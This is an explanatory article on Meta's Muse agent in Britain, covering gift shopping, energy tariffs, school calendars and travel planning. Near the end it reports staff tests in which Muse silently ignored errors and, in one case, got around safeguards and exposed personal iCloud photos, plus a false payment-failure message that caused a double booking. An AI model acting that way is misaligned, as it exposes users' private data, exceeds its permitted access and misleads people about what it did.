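Muse first has to turn "bakes her own bread" into things to search for. It can choose badly here, because a keen baker already owns the obvious presents. *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) gives a similar example of an uncle who likes woodworking and has far too many clamps, and advises adding a detail that an algorithm couldn't infer from the hobby. If the aunt complains that her loaves spread out flat, a proving basket, which holds the dough in shape while it rises, is a much better present than another bread knife.

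Muse then looks for products in two ways, according to Kaziukėnas' inspection of its code, reported by PPC Land. It can browse shops' websites, which is slow and breaks easily but works almost anywhere, or take structured product data from Shopify's catalogue, which is more exact. Shops in the catalogue may therefore be easier for Muse to find, although Kaziukėnas didn't measure whether Muse recommends them more often.

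Suppose Muse comes back on Thursday morning with three options:

| Gift | Price | Delivery | Total | Shop's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of proving baskets | £27.00 | £3.95 | £30.95 | Arrives in 3 to 5 working days |
| Cast-iron loaf tin | £37.50 | £4.50 | £42.00 | Arrives the next working day |
| Bread book and dough scraper | £31.00 | Free | £31.00 | Dispatched within a week |

The loaf tin goes over budget when Muse adds the delivery charge, so an agent that filters by the price on the product page would not rule it out. The shop gives a dispatch date for the book but no arrival date, so it could post the book on Christmas Eve and still meet its stated terms.

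The proving baskets are the best of the three, but they may arrive late. Delivery takes three to five working days, so an order placed on Thursday 17 December should arrive between Tuesday 22 and Thursday 24 December. Muse can search overnight, but it can't place the order until the user approves it. If the user doesn't read the approval request until Friday, the range becomes 23 to 29 December, because Christmas Day and the bank holiday on the following Monday aren't working days.

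If the shop offers next-day delivery for £6.95, the total is £33.95, which is still within the budget. An agent that always picks the cheapest delivery would leave £9.05 unspent and risk missing the date.

Muse could also enter the wrong delivery address. Link and Shop Pay can both supply a stored address, which for most people is their own home. A present meant to go straight to someone else could then be sent to the buyer, even if the order met the deadline and budget.

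The user could catch a late date or a wrong address at the approval prompt, but a more detailed request at the start can prevent most of these problems. MoveTheNeedle.news suggests giving the delivery postcode, setting a hard deadline and telling the agent to flag any dispatch date it can't confirm. For the aunt, the request might say: "She has plenty of knives and tins, but her loaves spread out flat. Send it to her address, and only show me things with a confirmed arrival date of 23 December or earlier."

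Checks at the checkout can't establish whether the recipient will like a present. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that a jumper in the wrong size gives the buyer clear grounds for a refund, but when a disappointing present matches its listing, the fault is in the request. According to the same article, Meta says Muse can use a shop's returns website for the user, again with the user's approval.

### The UK partners

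Faisal gives the longest list of British partners, with 15 names. Eleven are retailers, and the other four sell travel or parking.

| Type | Partners | What reports say about the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Sainsbury's, Ocado Retail | At Sainsbury's, Muse builds a basket and the order goes through the supermarket's own checkout; no details for Ocado |
| General goods and electricals | Argos, Currys | No details |
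| Clothing and sport | Marks & Spencer, ASOS, Debenhams Group, JD Sports | No details |
| Beauty and nutrition | LOOKFANTASTIC, Cult Beauty, MyProtein | No details |
| Travel and parking | Trainline, easyJet, Jet2, JustPark | No details |

The launch reports don't specify which of the 15 retailers let customers connect an account and which have only a website for Muse to browse. The quickest way to check a retailer is to look for it among the connectors in Muse's settings.

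Other reports give smaller numbers. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) counts 14 "retail and travel partners" but names only 11. All 11 are on Faisal's list of 15, which also includes LOOKFANTASTIC, Cult Beauty, MyProtein and JustPark. If both lists have the same origin, Business Quarter must have left one of those four out of its count, probably JustPark, since a parking service is the least obvious fit for "retail and travel".

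AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026) lists eight retail partners. It leaves out the travel companies, as its headline implies, but also Ocado, Argos and MyProtein. AiSeek compiles its stories from other outlets' reporting, and this one divides the eight into four fashion businesses and four others, so its source may have been a fashion trade article. The best figure for now is fifteen partners.

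Business Quarter reports that Sainsbury's worked directly with Meta on how Muse uses its online shop. A customer can give Muse a budget, dietary requirements or a meal plan, and it fills a basket from the available products and promotions. The basket can include Aldi Price Match products and items at Nectar Prices, the supermarket's discounts for loyalty scheme members. Muse can also buy from the website of Tu, Sainsbury's clothing brand. Sainsbury's remains responsible for delivery, changes, cancellations and customer service, so a customer whose Christmas food order goes wrong should contact the supermarket first.

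Some of these discounts depend on who is shopping. Which?'s *Sainsbury's launches personalised Nectar Prices for online shoppers* reports that members can save up to 30% on up to 10 extra products a week, chosen from what they usually buy, if they have linked their Nectar account to their online groceries account. If a £10 box of chocolates were one of a member's offers, they could pay as little as £7, but an agent browsing without their account would compare the £10 price with other shops' prices. Business Quarter doesn't specify whether Muse can use these personal offers or only the standard Nectar Prices.

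Muse can try any shop's website that doesn't block it, so a gift search isn't limited to the partner list. The proving baskets could come from a small baking supplier that has never dealt with Meta. A connected account is more useful for the Christmas food order than for gifts, because the customer wants much the same food as last year.

In the United States, Muse can shop at Walmart through the retailer's Agent Gateway, which opened in October. The gateway receives the shopper's request and returns matching products from Walmart's catalogue. AiSeek reports that customers can sign in and have Muse fill a basket without giving the agent their purchase history. This is better for privacy than a fully connected account, but Walmart controls which products Muse can choose from. Reports on the UK launch don't describe a similar system at any British partner.

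### Amazon's block

Amazon is the most important retailer missing from Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September, 12 days after the US launch, that Amazon had blocked Muse. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its site from Muse altogether. Its stated reasons were security, privacy and transparency. MoveTheNeedle.news, citing *Fortune*, adds that Amazon considers automated agents a breach of its user agreements.

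Meta refused the request, according to Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. People who try to use Muse on Amazon now get an automatic message about access by an unauthorised agent.

Amazon's security argument has some force, since shops struggle to tell shopping agents from malicious bots and Muse holds customers' logins. But Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out, because it sells adverts in its search results and fewer people see them when an agent goes straight to a product. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

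Amazon doesn't appear to be singling out Meta. It blocked ChatGPT from its website in November 2025, as TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* reported, and took action against a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity around the same time. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI.

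The two companies may still reach an agreement. *Fortune* reported in November that they were negotiating and that the talks included advertising placements and search visibility, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. These commercial terms suggest that security was not the only obstacle.

Bishop's report is about Amazon.com, and the coverage of the UK launch doesn't establish whether Amazon.co.uk blocks Muse too. It probably does, since Amazon's objections apply equally to both sites. A British user can check by asking Muse to open a product page on Amazon.co.uk.

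If Muse can't open Amazon, "the cheapest I found" means the cheapest at the shops it could open. Suppose the £27 proving baskets cost £21 on Amazon with free delivery by Saturday. Muse would still recommend paying £33.95 elsewhere, and nothing about the order would look wrong. The user would overpay by £12.95, more than a third of what they spent, even if the approval prompt and the payment system worked correctly.

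A price comparison that leaves out Amazon, the UK's biggest online shop, is incomplete, even though Amazon isn't always cheaper and many shoppers would rather buy elsewhere. The simplest fix is to search Amazon by hand once Muse has produced a shortlist, which takes a minute or two because the user now knows what to look for. The user can also ask Muse to list the shops it failed to open.

### How shopping agents choose between products

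Even in the shops it can open, Muse has to pick a few products from pages that may list hundreds. Researchers have built mock shops, where they can change one thing at a time, to study how AI agents make that choice.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had several AI models shop in a simulated online marketplace. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, ratings and reviews, and whether it carried a "sponsored" tag or an endorsement from the marketplace. This let them measure how much each one changed a model's choices.

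All the models favoured products in the top row but preferred different columns, so no single spot on the page was best for every agent. They were less likely to choose a product with a sponsored tag and more likely to choose one the marketplace endorsed. They generally preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but some gave them far more weight than others. The researchers also found that a seller could gain a substantial share of sales by slightly changing a product description to suit the AI buyer.

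In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents acting for customers dealt with AI agents acting for businesses. The customers' agents showed a related weakness, as they tended to accept the first proposal they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did.

Neither study tested Muse, which didn't exist until the following year. The size of these effects in Muse could be very different, because Meta has built its own model and software for finding products, and AI models have improved a great deal since 2025. The basic problem probably still applies, though. An agent can have a sensible-looking reason for its choice and still have chosen partly because of where the product was on the page.

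The baking example shows why this is hard to notice. If the shop lists its own favourite proving baskets first, at £27, and an equally good set for £19 further down, Muse may recommend the first set and correctly explain that it has good reviews and fits the budget. A user could test for this by asking Muse to sort the page by price and choose again. A different answer would suggest that the order mattered, but agents sometimes vary their answers anyway, so the user would need to repeat the test a few times to be sure.

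### What Meta earns when Muse buys something

Meta made $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, PPC Land reports, but Muse carries no adverts. The obvious ways for Muse to make money are therefore subscriptions and shopping.

When Muse launched in September, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring "commerce opportunities" that could bring in more revenue. He described the subscriptions as a way to help cover the computing costs of heavy users. By 9 November the plan had become the transaction fee that Ingham reported. Reports on the launch don't disclose the fee's rate or any payments between Meta and its 15 British partners. There may be no such payments, or the contracts may be confidential.

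The absence of adverts is good for shoppers, but Meta still has a financial interest in what they buy. If its fee were 2%, an invented figure, Meta would earn 78p on a £39 present and 54p on a £27 one. That 24p difference is a weak reason to push people towards more expensive gifts. Even across 10 million such orders, it would add only £2.4 million, which is a tiny sum for Meta and not worth losing users' trust.

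A bigger concern is that only some shops might pay the fee. Meta would then earn 54p if the baskets came from a shop that pays, and nothing if they came from one that doesn't or if Muse advised the user to bake something for the aunt instead. There is no evidence that Muse favours shops that pay, but a shopper would find such favouritism very hard to detect from the approval prompt.

The 2025 mock-shop study is only partly reassuring. Its models penalised products with a sponsored tag, so they may resist the adverts on a shop's own pages. But a fee agreed between Meta and a retailer wouldn't appear on those pages. To judge the risk, shoppers would need Meta to publish which shops pay, whether they all pay the same rate, and whether the fee affects what Muse recommends.

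## November 2026: finding a cheaper energy deal

In the launch announcement that Hutchinson quotes, Meta promised only that Muse would search for a cheaper energy deal, not that it would recommend a particular tariff, fill in an application or complete a switch.

Faisal's coverage seems to go further, putting bills under a heading about jobs "handed to an agent", but the examples that follow are sending an email, booking travel, chasing a refund and building a tracker. None of the 15 British partners on Faisal's list is an energy supplier or a comparison site. Muse would presumably have to use the ordinary websites of suppliers and comparison services, and some of them may block it.

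Even a search that stops at a list of tariffs can save or cost a household money, because people act on the list.

### The price cap in December and January

Households that have never chosen a tariff, or whose fixed deal has run out, are usually on their supplier's default tariff. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, caps what suppliers can charge them. Ofgem's *Changes to energy price cap between 1 October and 31 December 2026* explains that the cap sets a maximum price for each unit of energy and a maximum daily standing charge, which customers pay however much energy they use. The cap doesn't limit the total bill or apply to fixed deals.

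The cap changes every three months. Energy Saving Desk's *UK Energy Price Cap Winter 2026/27* (2026) gives these average unit rates for people who pay by Direct Debit, in pence per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit of energy on a bill:

| | October to December 2026 | January to March 2027 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Electricity** | 26.32p | 32.69p | 24% |
| **Gas** | 7.97p | 10.96p | 38% |

Ofgem announced the January cap on 25 November, the day after Muse reached Britain, so a user who tried the energy task on launch day got an answer without the new rates. Enerdata's *Ofgem plans to increase UK energy price cap by 26% starting 2027* (2026) puts the overall rise at 26% and reports that Ofgem blamed higher energy use in winter and higher wholesale gas prices linked to the conflict in the Middle East. Homes that use a lot of gas will see a bigger increase.

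The headline figure for January, £2,166 a year, is roughly what a typical household would pay if the January rates lasted for 12 months, so it's a poor starting point for anyone whose home isn't typical.

Muse is available across the UK, but the energy price cap covers only Great Britain. Someone in Belfast needs a comparison based on Northern Ireland's suppliers and prices.

### What a tariff costs over a year

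For each fuel, the calculation is:

**annual cost = 365 × daily standing charge + unit rate × annual kWh**

In this invented example, a couple in a small flat use 1,800 kWh of electricity and 6,000 kWh of gas a year. Muse finds them two one-year fixed tariffs.

| | Tariff A | Tariff B |
|---|---|---|
| **Electricity standing charge** | 40p a day | 60p a day |
| **Electricity unit rate** | 29p | 27p |
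| **Gas standing charge** | 20p a day | 40p a day |
| **Gas unit rate** | 9.8p | 8.5p |

On tariff A, electricity costs 365 × £0.40 + £0.29 × 1,800, which is £146 + £522 = £668. Gas costs 365 × £0.20 + £0.098 × 6,000, which is £73 + £588 = £661. The total is £1,329. By the same calculation, tariff B costs £705 for electricity and £656 for gas, a total of £1,361. Tariff A is £32 cheaper, even though both of its unit rates are higher.

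Suppose Muse doesn't have the annual figures. It finds a bill for January to March in the couple's email, showing 500 kWh of electricity and 2,500 kWh of gas, and multiplies by four. The electricity estimate is a bit high, but the gas estimate is 10,000 kWh, two-thirds more than they use in a year, because they barely use their heating in summer.

| Annual use | Tariff A | Tariff B | Cheaper tariff |
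|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct:** 1,800 kWh electricity, 6,000 kWh gas | £1,329 | £1,361 | A, by £32 |
| **Wrong:** 2,000 kWh electricity, 10,000 kWh gas | £1,779 | £1,755 | B, by £24 |

Muse would recommend tariff B, and the couple would pay £32 a year more than they needed to. The formula and the tariff details are correct, so checking them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

An exit fee can matter more than the choice between A and B. Suppose the couple are six months into a two-year fixed deal that costs them £1,384 a year. Tariff A would save them £55 over the next year. But if their supplier charges £30 per fuel to leave early, they would pay £60 in fees and end up £5 worse off. Default tariffs have no exit fees, and suppliers can't charge one in the last 49 days of a fixed deal, so customers near the end of a deal can avoid the fee by waiting.

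The new tariff may also have an exit fee. The couple won't pay it if they stay for the full year, but they should count it as a cost if they expect to move house or want to be free to leave if prices fall.

### Comparing a fixed deal with the default tariff

A couple on the default tariff have no exit fee, but they don't know what staying on it will cost. A search in December 2026 could most easily go wrong on that cost.

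If the default tariff's standing charges come to 85p a day for both fuels together, a year on that tariff in the same flat would cost £1,262 at December's unit rates, £67 less than tariff A. At January's rates it would cost £1,556, £227 more than tariff A. An agent that used the rates in force on the day of the search would therefore tell the couple to do nothing, just before a large price rise.

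The £227 saving isn't reliable either, since the January cap lasts only until the end of March. It's better to price the first three months at the January rates and then try different assumptions for the other nine. If rates fell back to December's level in April and stayed there, the default tariff would cost about £1,369 for the year. Tariff A would still be £40 cheaper, mostly because the couple use so much of their gas from January to March.

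If prices fell well below December's level, the default tariff could turn out cheaper. No agent can know this in advance, so a useful answer from Muse would give both the saving and the assumption about April behind it.

### Where Muse could get the figures

Muse could get most of what it needs from bills in the user's email, an online account with the supplier or a comparison site.

| Input | Where Muse could find it | What the user can check |
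|---|---|---|
| **Annual use in kWh** | A bill, an annual statement or the supplier account | Whether the figure covers a full year and comes from actual meter readings |
| **Region** | The postcode on a bill | Whether it's the current address |
| **Meter type** | A bill or the supplier account | Whether the home has one electricity rate or separate day and night rates |
| **Payment method** | A bill or the supplier account | Whether the quote is for Direct Debit, payment on receipt of a bill or prepayment |
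| **Unit rates and standing charges** | The new supplier's website or a comparison site | Whether they match the supplier's own quote and include VAT |
| **Contract length and exit fees** | The terms of the old and new tariffs | The end date of the current deal, and whether the fee is per fuel |

Suppliers charge different rates in different regions, which is easy to overlook. Ofgem's *Energy price cap unit rates and standing charges* lists the capped rates by region. The national averages are fine for a rough calculation but not for choosing between two tariffs that are £32 apart.

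Meter type can change the formula. For a home on Economy 7, a tariff with cheaper electricity at night, Muse needs to multiply day use by the day rate and night use by the night rate. If it applied the night rate to all use, the tariff would look cheaper than it is.

An agent could also misinterpret gas readings, because the meter measures volume and the supplier converts it to kWh for the bill. One cubic metre is about 11 kWh, so a metric meter would record the flat's annual 6,000 kWh as roughly 540 units. An agent that treated 540 as the annual kWh would underestimate the gas use by more than 90%, an error big enough for most people to notice when they see the estimated bill.

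The user can type in the details needed without connecting any accounts. It takes a few minutes to enter a postcode, the meter type, the payment method, two annual kWh figures and the details of the current tariff. KBY Technologies, in its guide to the regulators' advice, suggests starting small and not giving an agent access to bank accounts. Giving Muse access to a whole inbox doesn't seem worthwhile for a comparison that most people make once or twice a year.

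The user should ask Muse to list the figures beside the result, however it gets them, and should check the annual use first. In the example above, someone who knows that their last annual statement showed 6,000 kWh would immediately spot the 10,000 in the list, but couldn't if Muse replied only "Tariff B saves you £24".

### Signing up to a new supplier

If the user wants to switch, someone has to apply to the new supplier. The form typically asks for the address, the tariff, and the bank account for the Direct Debit. The new supplier then arranges the switch with the old one, usually within about five working days, and the energy still comes through the same pipes and wires.

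Link's single-use card suits a purchase from one shop for one amount, such as a pair of boots, but not an energy contract paid by Direct Debit. The contract can last a year or more, and the payments the supplier collects can vary. The supplier needs a sort code and account number, and Link's cap on the amount wouldn't apply to later payments.

A wrong usage figure would affect the couple's payments under the new contract, because suppliers often set monthly payments by dividing the estimated annual cost by 12. On tariff B, the incorrect estimate gives a payment of about £146 a month instead of £113. The extra £33 a month would build up as credit on their energy account, but they would have less to spend in the meantime.

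It's also unclear whether an energy application would trigger Muse's purchase prompt, since the customer may pay nothing on the day. A year-long contract ought to need approval too, but Meta's published examples don't include one. The safest approach is to ask Muse to find tariffs but not to submit an application. The user can then fill in the form, or at least take over the browser before the page that asks for bank details.

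Customers who sign up online normally have 14 days to cancel without paying an exit fee. This cooling-off period protects the couple better than anything in the approval prompt, because it gives them time to check the contract against an old bill. But if the switch has already happened when they cancel, they might have to pay for the energy they have used and arrange to return to their old supplier or choose another.

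### Ofgem's code for comparison sites

Ofgem's Confidence Code is a voluntary code of practice for websites that compare household energy tariffs. It applies only to sites that sign up, which must be independent of suppliers, keep commission from influencing their results, and give accurate prices.

The code doesn't automatically apply to an AI agent that searches for tariffs. Meta would have to seek accreditation for Muse, and the launch coverage doesn't mention any plan to do so. It's also uncertain how well the code would fit. A comparison site keeps a database of tariffs and uses the same calculation for every customer, whereas Muse may visit different websites and take different steps each time.

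Muse could sensibly use an accredited site, but the code would cover only the site's results, not what Muse did with them. If Muse entered 10,000 kWh instead of 6,000, the site would rank the tariffs correctly for that figure rather than for the household's actual use. Muse could also leave out a tariff when summarising the page, or miss the filter that switches between all available deals and only those the site can arrange itself.

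Comparison sites generally earn commission when a customer switches through them, which is why the code has rules about it. Meta also hasn't said whether its own transaction fee would apply to energy contracts. If it did, Meta would earn nothing by telling a household to keep its current deal, which is sometimes the right advice.

### Evidence that Muse can do it

The reports on the UK launch don't include a test of Muse on energy tariffs. KBY's summary of the BBC technology editor's week with the agent mentions no energy task. The closest result is for train tickets. Muse found them but couldn't book through the cheaper app the editor normally uses, so it left the booking to the editor. An energy search could plausibly end the same way, with Muse giving the user a tariff and a link.

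Until someone publishes a proper test, users can run a small one themselves. They can give Muse their annual kWh and postcode, ask for its three cheapest tariffs with every rate and fee, and enter the same details on an accredited comparison site. If the site lists a cheaper tariff that Muse missed, or the totals differ by more than a few pounds, they can use the formula to recalculate Muse's totals from its rates by hand.

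## November 2026: school calendars and itineraries from saved Reels

The other two jobs on Meta's list start from material the user already has. Muse uses school emails to fill in the calendar and saved videos to plan the holiday. It can do either without buying anything, so a user may never see a purchase prompt.

### How Muse could turn school emails into a calendar

Meta's demonstration starts with Muse searching a sample inbox for school messages. GeekRadar doesn't describe what comes next, but any agent doing this job would have to:

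1. find the messages
2. extract the date, time and place of each event, and which child it concerns
3. work out which message is the latest about each event, and look for clashes
4. add the entries to a calendar

Muse needs permission to read the email and to change the calendar. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reported in September that Muse can connect to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Calendar. Android Authority had listed both as possible connectors before the US launch. British users may have less choice, as *Meta Launches Muse in UK With 18-and-Over Access* (Cole, 2026) reports that Muse can't access many apps at the moment. Parents should therefore check that their own calendar is among the connectors.

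In a real inbox, a search for the school's name could miss an email from a parent who organises the Christmas fair. Some schools also send messages through their own app. Engadget reports that Muse can set up its own connection to a service with a public API. Without a public API, Muse would have to use the app's website, if there is one.

Relative dates can also cause errors. If a teacher emails on Friday 27 November to say that a trip is "next Tuesday", the trip is on 1 December. If Muse first processes the email on 3 December and counts from that day, it will put the trip in the calendar a week late.

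Muse could also put a correct entry in the wrong calendar. According to a Meta help page about its AI glasses, when someone has connected both a Google and an Outlook.com calendar, new events go into the one they connected first. The page isn't about Muse, but if Muse works the same way, a nativity play could end up in a parent's work calendar, where the rest of the family won't see it.

### A changed date and two schools

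In this invented example, a parent has a daughter, Ella, at primary school and a son, Sam, at secondary school. On Sunday 29 November, the parent asks Muse to put everything up to the end of term in the family calendar. The inbox contains three relevant emails:

- **16 November, primary school newsletter:** the nativity play is on Thursday 10 December at 2pm.
- **20 November, secondary school:** Sam's tutor will meet his parents on Tuesday 8 December at 2.30pm.
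- **27 November, primary school, with the subject "Costumes":** Ella needs a white T-shirt. The third paragraph mentions that the play has moved to Tuesday 8 December, at the same time.

| What Muse does | Date of the play in the calendar | What the parent notices |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the costume email | 10 December | Nothing, because there is no clash |
| Treats the two dates as two plays | 8 and 10 December | A duplicate, and a clash with Sam's meeting |
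| Uses the latest email | 8 December | A clash with Sam's meeting |

The tidiest of the three calendars is the wrong one. The parent would go to Sam's meeting while Ella was on stage, and might not find out until that evening. A wrong calendar entry is harder to notice than a wrong order because there is no total to approve or parcel to open, and nothing else reveals the mistake before the day itself.

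Even when the calendar is correct, the parent still has to decide between the play and the meeting. Muse shouldn't make that choice without being told which one the family can move. It could draft an email asking Sam's tutor for another time, but by default it would need the parent's approval before sending it.

The parent could also end up with a wrong date even if Muse got everything right on 29 November, because the school might announce on 1 December that the play had moved. To catch that, Muse would have to keep checking the inbox. Faisal reports that Meta suggests a weekly family planner as one use for a custom space in Muse. That would suit this job, but the parent would have to let Muse read their email for weeks instead of for one search. Repeating the search every Sunday until the end of term is a reasonable compromise.

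Another problem is that the two schools use the same words for different dates. Suppose the primary school is closed to pupils for staff training on Monday 4 January, but the secondary school is open. If Muse adds an entry that just reads "School closed", Sam could miss the first day of term.

The parent can spot these mistakes much more easily by asking Muse to start every entry with the child's name and include the subject and date of the email it used. If the entry for the play cites a newsletter from 16 November, the parent knows to check it against anything more recent.

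### Does Muse ask before it changes a calendar?

Cole reports that, by default, the user has to approve everything Muse does, so a new user will probably get an approval prompt for a calendar entry. Someone who has loosened the settings may not get one if Muse treats the entry as a low-risk task.

The approval prompt might not help much anyway. If Muse asks to add 12 events, the parent is likely to glance at the list and agree. The wrong date for the play looks plausible because it comes from a genuine school email.

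Muse ought to ask before inviting guests, because this sends a message to other people. If it adds Ella's grandparents to the entry, the calendar service will normally email them an invitation. If Muse doesn't ask first and the date is wrong, they may turn up on the wrong day too.

Engadget quotes Meta's admission that "Muse can and will still make mistakes". Meta expects its safety systems to make these mistakes rarer and less harmful, but this is less reassuring for calendars than for purchases, because an entry with the wrong date can pass Sentinel's checks.

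### Children and other parents in the inbox

Muse is only for adults, but a parent's inbox holds a lot of information about children. School emails can mention a pupil's allergies, behaviour or extra support in class. A message about a birthday party might include the names and phone numbers of a dozen other parents, none of whom agreed to let Muse process their details.

Paul Arnold of the ICO told Meta before the launch that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, Cole reports. The wider public includes the other parents. But only the user can use the controls Meta has described, such as disconnecting an account or telling Muse to forget something, and the other parents probably won't know that Muse has read the message. UK data protection law gives Meta duties in this situation, whatever the user chooses.

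Meta lets users opt out of having it train AI models on their "interactions", but its launch post doesn't specify whether these include the emails Muse reads, so it makes sense to opt out before connecting an inbox.

Most families don't need to connect their inbox. A parent can paste the school's messages into the chat and leave out other people's details. This takes a few minutes and avoids the risk that Muse misses an email when searching the inbox. A parent who wants Muse to keep checking for new messages could give the schools a separate email address and connect only that one.

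### How Muse gets access to saved Reels

In September, Meta's example was a recipe Reel that Muse turned into a grocery list. Engadget described a larger version of the same job, in which Muse goes through all of someone's saved recipe videos on Instagram and Facebook and puts them into a more readable format. Recipe videos usually contain most of what a grocery list needs. A travel itinerary is harder because a clip of a restaurant rarely includes its opening hours.

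*Meta Brings Muse Into Instagram DMs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a feature that Meta announced on the day of the UK launch, which puts Muse in Instagram's direct messages. A user can send Muse a saved Reel of a holiday destination, and Muse builds an itinerary around it. According to Faisal, users have to connect their Instagram and Muse accounts before Muse can work with what they have saved.

British users don't have that feature yet. Meta is releasing it in the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore, and hasn't announced a date for the UK. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram* that Instagram will also prompt people to use Muse to sort their saved content. Meta has limited this prompt to the US and Canada for now, which probably explains why TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* says the full range of features is available only in those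 two countries.

Reports on the UK launch don't describe the steps, but the task presumably starts in Muse's own app, on its website or in WhatsApp, after the user has connected Instagram. If Muse can't open the saved posts, the user could try pasting links to the Reels.

Connecting Instagram gives Meta much less new information than connecting an inbox, because Meta already has a record of what people save on Instagram. Engadget reports that Meta says it doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, but that some interactions, such as shopping, could "indirectly" influence the ads people see. Booking a flight through Muse might have that effect.

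### Does Muse process the video or the caption?

The coverage doesn't establish whether Instagram passes Muse a saved Reel's video, only its caption and location tag, or all of them. Muse Spark accepts video, so it should be able to process the clip itself if Instagram provides it.

Many travel Reels show the names of the places on screen but have a caption like "Save this for your next trip!" If Muse used only the caption, it would have almost no information for an itinerary. It could then ask the user for the names or, worse, substitute popular places in the same city.

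Users can test whether Muse processes a Reel's sound as well as its images by trying two Reels, one with the place name only in on-screen text and one with it only in the voiceover. If Muse gets the first right and the second wrong, it is probably processing the images but not the sound. Obscure places make a better test, because Muse could recognise a famous landmark without any text.

### From four clips to a weekend

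Suppose a couple want to spend a weekend in Porto in March and have saved four Reels. The places and prices are invented.

| Place | What the Reel contains | What Muse has to find out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile museum | Its name, in the caption | Opening days | Closed on Mondays |
| Bakery | A shopfront and the caption "best custard tarts in Porto" | Which bakery it is | Two likely matches |
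| Beach restaurant | Its name, on screen | Whether it opens in March | Closed until Easter |
| Hilltop viewpoint | A location tag | The time of sunset and how to get there | Best on a clear evening |

Muse first has to turn the clips into a list of real places. It should ask about the bakery, since the clip doesn't show which one it is. If it guesses, the itinerary will give an exact address that looks as reliable as the museum's. The couple could ask Muse to mark every uncertain match.

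Saved Reels also go out of date. The restaurant clip might date from August two years ago, so Muse needs to check the restaurant's own website, and even that may not list winter hours.

Muse then has to choose dates, and the cheapest flights may not suit the plan. Suppose flying out on Friday and back on Sunday costs £118 each, while flying out on Sunday evening and back early on Tuesday costs £62 each. The second trip saves the couple £112 in total, but their only full day would be Monday, when the museum is closed. An agent told only to "keep it cheap" could easily recommend that trip, even if the couple were mainly going for the museum.

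With the Friday flights, Muse could put the museum and the bakery on Saturday morning and the viewpoint at sunset. It should allow time to travel between them, because places that look close on a map can be a long walk apart in a hilly city.

The couple may want to wait for a lower fare. Muse's App Store listing, which Android Authority covered before the launch, advertised price tracking for tickets and reservations. Muse would still need the couple's approval before buying, and the fare could rise again before they gave it.

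### Which bookings Muse can retrieve or make

As with the retailers, reports don't specify which of Meta's four travel and parking partners (Trainline, easyJet, Jet2 and JustPark) let customers connect an account. Finding an existing booking is much more useful with a travel company than with a clothes shop, so at least one of the four probably lets customers connect an account.

If the couple can't connect an account, planning the itinerary is only slightly less convenient, because they can type in the times of any flights they have already booked.

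Making a new booking is harder and needs the user's approval, like any other purchase. The launch coverage doesn't include a completed booking with any of the four companies, or details of which ones require customers to finish on the company's website. The BBC's tester had to take over when Muse couldn't complete a train booking, and other users may have to do the same.

Separate approvals could also leave a trip half booked. If the couple approve £236 for the flights in the morning and don't see the hotel request until the evening, the room may have gone. They can avoid this by asking Muse to book a room with free cancellation first, then the flights. A package holiday, which Jet2 sells, would also help, because the flights and hotel are one purchase.

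It's less clear whether Muse would ask for approval before booking a restaurant. Muse connects to the booking service OpenTable, where many reservations are free, and a free reservation might not count as a purchase and trigger the purchase prompt. Some restaurants charge customers who don't turn up, so the couple should tell Muse to ask before it reserves a table.

Before approving the flights in the basket, the couple should check the airports, compare the names with their passports and compare the dates with their own calendar, because airlines often charge to change a date or correct a name.

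## September to December 2026: what testers and Meta staff found

Most of the evidence on how well Muse works comes from the US and Canada, where reviewers and Meta employees have used it since September. Few people had tested it in Britain by the end of November.

### Staff tests before the US launch

Meta employees testing Muse in the week of its US launch had mixed results, according to internal posts seen by Reuters reporter Katie Paul. One employee praised it as useful for arranging holiday logistics, which is close to the itinerary task that Meta later promoted in Britain.

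Others found it unreliable. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online*, which summarises the Reuters report, an agent monitoring hard-to-find tickets stopped refreshing the page, and Muse sometimes ignored errors without telling the user. The same could happen to anyone who asks it to watch a fare or the price of a present. If they hear nothing, they may not know whether the price hasn't fallen or Muse has stopped checking.

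In a more alarming case, an employee who asked Muse to identify the toys in photos of a child's birthday party reported that it got around safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos. Meta had already delayed the launch to work on security. An executive told Paul that this work had brought Muse up to the minimum standard for release, but that nobody could rule out mistakes.

### A hotel room, a pizza and a school form

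Two reviews on 12 September gave very different first impressions of Muse. Karissa Bell (2026), who tested it for a few days for Engadget, found it very easy to learn in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* described a hotel booking that nearly left the reporter with an extra bill.

According to a French summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), the reporter asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica, California. Muse displayed an error message saying the payment had failed, although the money had left the card. After the reporter sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had made two separate bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, which saved the reporter another $408 plus taxes and fees. AI agents wrote the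 summary and the site published it without a human reading it first, so some details may be wrong.

A false error message is worse than a real payment failure, because people naturally try again and pay twice. Link advises checking the shop's order history before retrying. Either that or checking the bank's app should show whether the first attempt went through.

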